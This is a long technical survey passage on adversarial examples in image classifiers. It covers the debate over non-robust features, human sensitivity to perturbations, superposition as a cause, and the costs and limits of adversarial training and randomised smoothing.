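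The version with random targets is weaker evidence because the perturbations can also contain traces of the features people see. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack with a small budget can't reverse it, but can raise it by 0.1 in every image labelled "cat". With random labels, the original values average out, and the network can learn from the small difference that remains. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested for this by training a linear classifier on only ten robust features. After learning from the random-target images, the classifier reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so visible features could account for at least part of the 63.3%. After learning from the next-class images, it reached 6.8%, below chance, because the visible features in those images point to the wrong answer.

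The experiment may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on the same task tend to learn the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation that changes those patterns affects all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by attacks built on the original network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that transfer comes from how networks pack features together.

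If fragile patterns help a network classify images, they also make it harder to say what its units detect. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), Dong, Su and colleagues made ten adversarial versions of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the real and altered images that activated each unit most. Among the real photographs, one unit in a late layer of VGG-16 seemed to detect birds' heads. Among the altered images, it responded to all sorts of objects, most of which the network had been fooled into calling birds, but not to actual birds. Ilyas and colleagues argued that an explanation method that steers its pictures towards what people find natural may hide patterns that the network uses.

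### Bugs as well as features

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments on the paper and the original team's replies. One comment, Wallace's (2019) *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. He also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A network trained on the labelled clothing recognised 91% of real digits.

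Wallace's explanation was that labels chosen by a trained network contain information about how that network works, so a second network trained on them can partly copy it. He is right that success with wrong labels doesn't always prove there are invisible patterns. A network that mistakes a horse on grass for a frog may have learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and people can see green too. But in the next-class experiment a fixed rule sets the labels, so they contain no information about the network, and the information has to come from the perturbations. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team added that, as they had argued, copying a network's features produces a good classifier only if those features work on real images.

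In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made a more direct challenge by building adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. His attack uses gradient descent to minimise the sum of two losses, one that is low when the network under attack returns the target class and one that is low when ten other networks, trained separately on the same task, still return the correct class. This should produce an image that fools only the network under attack. He then repeated the next-class experiment with ordinary PGD and with his attack.

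| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the attacked network | Also gives the target class in a new network | After retraining: correct labels on clean images | After retraining: shifted labels on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ ε = 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 ε = 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

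His attack was almost as successful as PGD against its own target, but it hardly ever transferred, and a network trained on the perturbed images learned only their visible content. Small perturbations can therefore fool a network without using patterns that help to classify real images. However, the images may still contain hidden signals, because the second loss pushes each image towards its own class in the other ten networks. This could strengthen that class's faint patterns and make the shifted labels easier to learn.

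The PGD rows also show that the original result varies with the set-up. With the L∞ budget, Nakkiran's retrained network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found with a different network and a smaller L2 budget. The network still learned something from the perturbations, since 23.7% is well above chance, but the visible content had more influence.

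Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight random noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after a single pass through the data. But when he trained it until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its answer on almost every test image. As in Tanay and Griffin's experiments, the fragility came from fitting chance features of the training data.

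The original team agreed that such bugs exist and said they had never meant to rule them out. They argued that fixing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable through useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations didn't transfer to other networks, and that networks trained on the perturbed images didn't learn to classify ordinary ones, as expected if transfer depends on shared features.

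Crawford and colleagues have since tried to measure how common each kind is. They attacked one network and showed the image before and after the attack to four others, which had the same design but different random starting weights. They counted the perturbation as using features of the data if the four networks changed their answers about as much as they would between real images of the two classes, and as a bug if the answers barely changed. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful attacks at small budgets were bugs, while most of those at larger budgets used features. Adversarially trained networks resisted the bugs well, but could be fooled once the budget was large enough to change the predictive patterns, at about 32/255.

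A second test in the same paper supports the distinction. The team randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured attacked images. The network had been trained on ordinary images changed in the same ways, so a pattern it learned from the data should survive, while a quirk at one exact point in pixel space need not. With a budget of 16/255, images from ordinary PGD kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Images from Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to their original label. The measure relies on the assumption that networks with the same design and training data share features but not bugs, and the team accepts that there is probably no sharp line between the two.

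### Do the patterns matter outside the experiments?

Fragile patterns could be useful to a classifier but of little use for anything else. To test this, Li and colleagues took images from the standard filter, in which the fragile patterns match the label but the visible content doesn't. They trained networks on these images with three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning, which gives similar activations to different crops of one picture; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations.

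For contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, this classifier reached 43% of the accuracy that the same method achieves with ordinary images. With images from the robust filter, it reached 79%. The lowest figure for the fragile patterns across all the methods was 31%. Attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images so that a network associates it with a label.

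The comparison with a backdoor goes too far, because the earlier networks succeeded on clean test photographs to which nobody had added the patterns. The test was also hard for the fragile patterns, because training without labels does little to make a network preserve a faint trace of one picture when a second picture fills the frame. But the results show that these patterns depend on what a network is trained to do. Patterns extracted from a network trained by contrastive learning gave 60% accuracy with that method but only 19% with labels.

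In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the influence of fragile patterns on unmodified photographs. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Only the standard network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the robust one on 4.3%. They suspected that fine detail was helping the standard network in the first group and misleading it in the second, so they blurred the images by removing high frequencies. The standard network's accuracy on the first group fell from 100% to 23.7%. In the second group, a milder blur raised its accuracy from 0% to 31.8%, while on images that both networks had got right it fell only to 85.1%.

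The way the groups were chosen guarantees part of this pattern. A group that starts at 0% can only improve and one that starts at 100% can only get worse, so almost any change to borderline images would move both figures in these directions. Trimming 2% off the edges removed about a third of the images from the second group, but a similar number of new ones took their place, as one would expect if many images were borderline. The fall to 23.7% is large enough to suggest that the standard network relies on fine detail for many of its correct answers, but the evidence that fine detail misleads it is weaker.

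The original claim still holds in part. Ordinary images contain patterns that are fragile and hard for people to see, networks trained with labels learn them, and standard attacks exploit them. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical images. Nakkiran's attack and the small-budget results of Crawford and colleagues both contradict the stronger reading, that every adversarial perturbation is a hidden signal.

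### Do people respond to them too?

If perturbations contain real information about a class, they might slightly influence people without their noticing. Elsayed and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They built perturbations that fooled many networks at once, flashed each altered image for less than a tenth of a second, and then covered it with random patterns to cut short viewers' visual processing. Viewers had to choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations lowered their accuracy. When the picture showed neither class, viewers chose the attack's target class more often than chance. Turning the perturbation upside down before adding it lowered accuracy less, so the effect wasn't just due to added noise.

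These perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, four times the common limit of 8, and were visible on a screen. Wiyatno and colleagues see the result as a sign that human and machine vision correspond closely, and suggest that defences might draw on whatever protects people under normal viewing conditions.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. They perturbed each version towards a different class and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. The photograph didn't have to contain a cat. People picked the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

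The bias was small, and a forced choice is designed to reveal small biases. If people picked the expected image 52% of the time, for instance, about 2,500 choices would be enough to distinguish this from chance, although a single choice would be almost no evidence of a bias. The same perturbations can change a network's label outright, whereas people in these experiments only leaned slightly towards one answer when forced to choose.

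In another kind of experiment, people choose which label they think a computer would give an image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that they scored well above chance on most of the adversarial images tested. This shows that the images contain clues people can use, but guessing what a machine would say is different from seeing the object oneself.

People's small bias towards the attacker's chosen class is good evidence that some perturbations aren't pure noise, because noise would not favour that class. It is weaker evidence for non-robust features, since the bias could come from faint versions of features that people already use. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that gets a dog classified as a plane and makes the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. A viewer asked which of two dogs looks more like a plane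 might well pick the bluer one. Building perturbations to fool many networks at once probably favours such shared, visible cues.

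## Does packing many features into few dimensions cause it?

Fragile patterns in the data explain some attacks, but not the ones Nakkiran built to exploit a single network. Another possible cause is how networks store what they have learned. An image can show thousands of properties that help to classify it, such as curves, fur, wheels and eyes, but a layer may have only a few hundred dimensions. If the layer represents more properties than it has dimensions, the directions that represent them overlap, so an attacker can disturb one property by changing others.

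### Five features in a plane

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out this idea in small networks and suggested a link to adversarial examples. In their work, a feature is a property of the input that a layer represents as a direction in its activations. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂, … and directions v₁, v₂, …, the layer's activations are

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

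Superposition means that there are more features than dimensions. To read feature j, a later layer can take the inner product of h with vⱼ. If every direction has length 1, the result is

h·vⱼ = aⱼ + (the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features i).

The sum is called interference. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with m dimensions can have at most m perpendicular directions.

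A plane can represent five features as unit vectors spaced 72° apart. The inner product is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the other pairs. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The network can remove the errors by subtracting 0.31 from every readout and applying a ReLU. This leaves feature 1 at 0.69, and larger weights can bring it back to 1. This correction works well as long as features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, so two rarely occur together.

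An attacker can create combinations of features that rarely occur naturally. Raising both neighbours of feature 1 by 0.5 adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.31 ≈ 0.31 to feature 1's readout, even if feature 1 is absent. The parts of the two neighbours perpendicular to feature 1 cancel, so the activations are exactly those of a weakly present feature 1, and every later layer responds identically. Subtracting 0.31 from the readout would still remove this error, but not the error of 0.62 from raising both neighbours by 1.

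Lowering the two features on the far side also raises the readout. If an attacker can change the feature strengths by at most ε in L2 norm, they can change the readout by up to ε times the length of (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), or 1.58ε. Without overlap, the limit would be ε. Even an attacker who leaves feature 1 alone can change its readout by up to 1.22ε. For n features spread evenly over m dimensions, the factor of 1.58 becomes √(n/m).

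### Small networks that learn to compress

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list x of n features into m numbers, h = Wx, and then rebuild the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The networks stored only m features when the features were rarely zero, but stored more when the features were sparse (often zero). Five equally important sparse features stored in two dimensions formed the pentagon described above.

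The team then attacked the networks with changes of up to 10% of the average input's L2 norm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition appeared, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. These attacks were hard to find by gradient descent because the ReLUs were usually at zero (a case of gradient masking), so the team calculated them from the weights. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks as large as 80% of the input's norm. The team hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

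*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* has a bolder title. For this paper, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of the interpretability company Goodfire trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. They attacked the networks by adding a little noise, to get round the masking, and then taking one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with sparsity and superposition, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

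Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, so these networks did not all face the same task. Gorton and Lewis argued that this should weaken the effect they found, because an attacker can act through fewer ReLUs when fewer features are active. They also changed superposition without changing the underlying data, by training new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension and were more robust. In one pair they compared in detail, the standard network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

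The robust networks were often harder to attack than we would expect from their remaining superposition. Either the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number, as Gorton and Lewis suspect, or adversarial training also helps in some other way.

### The best attack on a compressed classifier

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues studied a small classifier for which they could calculate the best attack exactly. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest total. The network compresses all the inputs into m numbers, h = Wₑx, and gives class c the score w_c·h, where w_c is the direction for that class. The correct class is easy to recalculate after a perturbation, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's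 answer but not the correct one.

Suppose the attacker wants class t to overtake class s:

1. The lead of t over s is (w_t − w_s)·h.
2. A perturbation δ changes h by Wₑδ, so it changes the lead by (w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ, which equals δ·Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).
3. For a δ of fixed length, this is largest when δ points in the same direction as Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The best attack therefore changes input i in proportion to vᵢ·(w_t − w_s), where vᵢ is input i's direction in the compressed layer. In the trained networks, vᵢ was nearly the same as the direction of input i's class. If the class directions were perpendicular, the attack would change only the inputs for classes s and t.

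In the pentagon, with one input per class, the best attack to make class 2 overtake class 1 changes the five inputs in the proportions −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The largest changes are to inputs 3 and 5, which should have no bearing on the choice. For example, if the inputs are (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0, 0), class 1 scores 0.59 and class 2 scores 0.45, so the network correctly chooses class 1. Raising the third input to 0.2 lowers class 1's score to 0.43 and raises class 2's to 0.52. The network now chooses class 2, although the first input is still the largest.

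The team compared the directions given by this formula with those of successful PGD attacks. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, while random directions scored about 0. Two attacks that don't use the network's gradient matched the formula less closely. On the largest network, an attack that estimates the gradient from small trial changes scored 0.79, and the Square Attack scored 0.55.

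The close match with PGD is weak evidence that superposition is to blame. In a linear network, the formula is simply the gradient of the lead, so a gradient attack should find it whether or not the features overlap. Varying the amount of compression is a better test. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 fell as the number of classes per dimension rose:

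| Size of the compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension are below 100%, presumably because the networks already got some inputs wrong or some perturbations changed the correct answer.

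### Why the same attack might work on another network

The formula also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions in the compressed layer together changes every activation but none of the inner products between them, so the best attack stays the same. Two networks whose features have the same arrangement up to a rotation therefore share their best attacks, even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other.

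Stevinson and colleagues expected the training data to influence this arrangement, because features that often occur together cause the most trouble if they interfere. They trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, 33% when they came in linked pairs, and 98% when the classes formed a ring, with neighbours on the ring often active together. For six classes in two dimensions, the similarity between the arrangements in different networks rose in the same order, from 0.18 to 0.47 to 0.92.

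This could explain why the networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of MNIST were vulnerable to some of the same perturbations, because the same features would tend to occur together in both halves. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, that networks learn the same fragile patterns, also predicts that perturbations will transfer between networks, so we can't tell from transfer alone which explanation is right.

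The superposition account has more difficulty explaining how a network learned to recognise cats from altered pictures of birds. If the perturbations only activated unrelated features that happen to overlap with "cat" in the first network, a new network should learn to associate those features with the label, which would not help it recognise real cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. This might explain the result if the new network arranges its features in a similar way, but their experiments don't test this.

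### Active features in ResNet-18

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image classifier, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They trained these on activations from a standard ResNet-18 and from versions trained adversarially with increasingly large perturbations. The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoder could rebuild its activations from a given number of directions.

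Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But the activations of robust networks may vary in fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to rebuild. With fewer dimensions, the remaining features could even overlap more.

They also counted how many dictionary features were active for clean and attacked images:

| Part of the network | Clean images | Fast gradient sign method | PGD |
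|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, PGD raised the count from about 126 to 351, a factor of 2.8. A plotting bug exaggerated the differences in the paper's original chart, and the September 2025 revision fixed it. It remains unclear why the paper gives the four stages widths of 256 to 2,048 channels, which are the widths of the larger ResNet-50, when the last stage of ResNet-18 has 512.

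If attacks exploit interference, they should increase the number of active features, but such an increase could have other causes. A perturbation that adds faint cat patterns to a picture of a bird would also activate more features. Any unusual activations might do the same, because the autoencoder learned its dictionary from ordinary images. The one-step attack hardly changed the number of active features in the last stage, so adversarial perturbations do not always cause a large increase.

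A preliminary test by Stevinson and colleagues suggests that such dictionaries capture the effect of an attack. They replaced the activations of a CLIP image network, one layer at a time, with an autoencoder's reconstruction. In the four layers they report, the network still misclassified 89% to 99% of the attacked images.

### Widening a vision transformer

Stevinson and colleagues also controlled compression in image classifiers by training vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. They tested whether the overlap between class directions predicts how an attack changes the other classes' scores. For instance, an attack that changes the prediction from "truck" to "car" may also raise the score for "ship" and lower it for "horse".

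For each successful attack, they calculated two numbers for every class except the original and the new one. The first is the change in that class's score predicted from the gradient at the original image when the perturbation is added. The second is the overlap w_c·(w_t − w_s), which depends only on the last layer's weights. The table gives the average correlation between the two, along with the network's accuracy at an L∞ budget of 2/255 and on images with common corruptions such as blur and noise.

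| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.16 as the layer widens, which the theory predicts. The same trend appeared on three other image collections and in two other network designs. But the correlation describes the side effects of an attack, not how easily the attack succeeds. With ten class directions in a plane, almost any move from "truck" to "car" has to change the other scores in a predictable way.

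Accuracy under attack is a more direct test of whether overlap makes the network vulnerable. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap to a fifth but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy on clean images rose much more, so the attack overturned a larger share of the wide network's correct answers (about 85%, compared with 80% for the narrowest). The remaining overlap of 0.12 is close to the 0.11 that results when ten directions point as far away from each other as possible, so there was little overlap left to remove.

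The team included these figures in an appendix to rule out a different explanation, that narrow networks are fragile simply because they have less capacity. They argued that if this were the cause, robust accuracy should have risen with the layer's width, as accuracy on corrupted images did. But the same reasoning also counts against the idea that overlap between class directions is the main cause of these networks' vulnerability.

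The test does not show whether features overlap in earlier layers, where a network may need to represent far more than ten of them. The team also trained transformers without a narrow layer, using increasingly strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the penalty increased, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This suggests that ordinary training settings can crowd the classes together even in a wide layer, but the correlation again measures the pattern of the attack, not its success.

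### A sufficient cause, but perhaps not the main one

Compressing the toy classifier's inputs made an accurate network vulnerable, which shows that superposition can be enough to cause adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to fool a logistic regression classifier of 3s and 7s almost every time, even though logistic regression has no hidden layer in which to pack features.

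Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause in real image classifiers, but they had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness. Their adversarial training experiments change robustness instead, so they can't show how much of the original weakness came from superposition.

Another gap between the toy networks and image classifiers is that an attacker can change the toy networks' features directly, but can change only the pixels of an image. Superposition explains how small changes in many features can add up to a large error in another, but not why an invisible change to the pixels changes those features. The linear explanation, in which thousands of tiny changes add up in one weighted sum, may still be needed for that step.

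By the √(n/m) formula, storing five features per dimension makes a readout only about 2.2 times as sensitive. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the errors build up because the attacker can exploit interference again in each layer. If the full factor applied in eight layers in a row, sensitivity would grow by a factor of (√5)⁸ = 625, but a single perturbation may not be able to line up the interference in every layer. No experiment described here measures how much of this growth occurs in a real classifier.

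### Neurons that seem to have one meaning

Some of the evidence for superposition in real networks came from polysemantic neurons, which seem to respond to unrelated things. A well-known example in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped to popularise the superposition account, argued that the field had misread this evidence. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes inhibit it.

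Cammarata's figures come from language models. *I Can See Everything*, on the blog thezvi, quotes his preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, gives a figure of about 70% in a random sample of 500 neurons, compared with 1.7% of all the model's neurons in his 2023 work. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that some of his examples look polysemantic.

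Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be perpendicular to each other without lining up with individual neurons. Each neuron then responds to several features, although the layer has room for all of them. However, a layer in which every neuron had exactly one meaning would not be in superposition, because if a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one.

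Cammarata's estimates are weaker than that, because a neuron that responds mainly to one thing can still respond faintly to others. In some of the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, many neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others. These neurons would have seemed to have a single meaning if judged only by their strongest activations. The weak responses matter little when naming a neuron, but an attacker can add up many of them.

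Evidence from vision models also suggests that examining neurons one at a time misses some features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons, and to split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a month after Cammarata's essay, still describes superposition as a property of a layer's representation. In the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, some overlap is unavoidable whatever the neurons represent, because 1,000 class directions can't all be perpendicular in 512 dimensions.

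If Cammarata is right about the V-shape neuron, cats and cars overlap in that layer because they share a real visual property, not because the network had too few dimensions to separate them. An attacker could still exploit the overlap, since raising the neuron's activation would affect the evidence for both, but adding dimensions would not necessarily remove the overlap.

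## How much of the weakness can training remove?

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist, but the most successful defence, adversarial training, doesn't depend on the answer. Throughout training, it alters images to fool the network and teaches the network to label them correctly. This makes networks much harder to fool, but it needs far more computing and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

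### Training against an attacker

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over training images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the attacked images.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical recipe for CIFAR-10:

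1. Take a batch of one or two thousand images and give each a random perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel value.
2. Improve each perturbation with ten steps of PGD, using a step size of 2/255.
3. Keep the perturbations fixed and change the weights slightly to lower the loss.
4. Attack the next batch from scratch, because the weights have changed.

The third step treats the worst perturbation as fixed, even though it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and has a single worst perturbation, because the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights then equals the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, so the trained network comes with no guarantee.

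Ilyas and colleagues showed that adversarial training gives less weight to faint patterns, even useful ones, which lowers clean accuracy. For example, suppose pixel i of a linear classifier's input averages μᵢ above the midpoint in one class and μᵢ below it in the other. Giving the pixel a weight wᵢ of the right sign adds |wᵢ|μᵢ to the correct class's average lead, but also lets an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε subtract ε|wᵢ|. If μᵢ is smaller than ε, using the pixel reduces the average lead under attack, however reliably it predicts the label.

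According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. A rough count gives a similar figure. Calculating the network's output takes about one unit of work, as does calculating the gradient for the pixels or the gradient for the weights, so an ordinary training step takes three. An attack step doesn't need the gradient for the weights, so it takes two units, and ten attack steps take 20. The update takes another six, because this recipe uses the TRADES loss, which compares the network's answers on the clean and attacked versions of each image. The total is 26 units instead of three.

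Training with a one-step attack takes much less computation than training with a multi-step attack and can work almost as well. In CIFAR-100 tests reported in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one-step training gave a robust accuracy of 22.7% at 8/255, compared with 23.8% for ten-step training. At 32/255, however, robust accuracy was zero with one-step training and 4.1% with ten-step training.

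One-step training can also fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses its robustness to attacks with more steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training recipe that failed this way in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs failed, and a ResNet-18 reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

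*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models and found that adversarial training usually improved resistance to both attacks and random perturbations. Training methods designed for random perturbations preserved more accuracy on unaltered images but gave less protection against attacks.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing provides the guarantee that adversarial training lacks. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose this answer would win a share p_A of the votes over all possible noise, and the runner-up a share p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

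R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The guarantee holds because moving the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote shares can't change far. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. For a 224-by-224 colour image, this is equivalent to changing every value by less than one step out of 255. Covering every L∞ perturbation of 4/255 would take a radius of about 6.1. The method also needs many predictions per image to estimate the vote shares, and a network that can classify very noisy pictures.

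### Current scores and their cost

In July 2026, Bunzel compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary networks. In the table, "accuracy cost" is the average difference in clean accuracy between a robust model and an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

| Test | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Most robust model: clean | Most robust model: robust | Accuracy cost (points) |
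|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 95.5% | 87.28% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 75.1% | 44.78% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 78.8% | 62.12% | 8.5 |

Even with only ten classes, the most robust network misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the best model misclassifies more than half.

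The accuracy losses are approximate. For 94 models, Bunzel had no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used a related one instead. If only exact matches are counted, the average loss rises from 7.6 to 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and falls from 17.5 to 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The true loss may be higher, because some robust models were trained on extra data, while many of the ordinary networks' accuracies come from older training recipes. Designers can recover some of the loss by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one. One such hybrid, MixedNUTS, came within 4.3 points of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy.

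The leaderboard has changed little recently, and Bunzel's newest entry dates from 2024. Researchers still use these models as a reference. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) tested ImageNet networks from RobustBench on 1,000 images. For 11 of the networks, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD, so the measured robustness of adversarially trained networks still depends on the choice of attack.

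A high score also applies only to the kind of perturbation tested. *Auto-ART* compared the robustness of ten leading CIFAR-10 models from the L∞ leaderboard across several norms and reported an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points.

### More data and larger networks

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much further adversarial training could go with more resources. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images made by image generators. They then fitted formulas to the results. For perfectly realistic images, one of these is

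loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + c,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but c remains. Less realistic images raise both B and c.

The formulas suggested that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. The team used the same computing budget to train a network less than a third of its size on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. A larger run, with 500 million training samples, reached 73.71%. The current CIFAR-10 leader has the same design as that network and adds a step after training that suppresses small variations in its activations.

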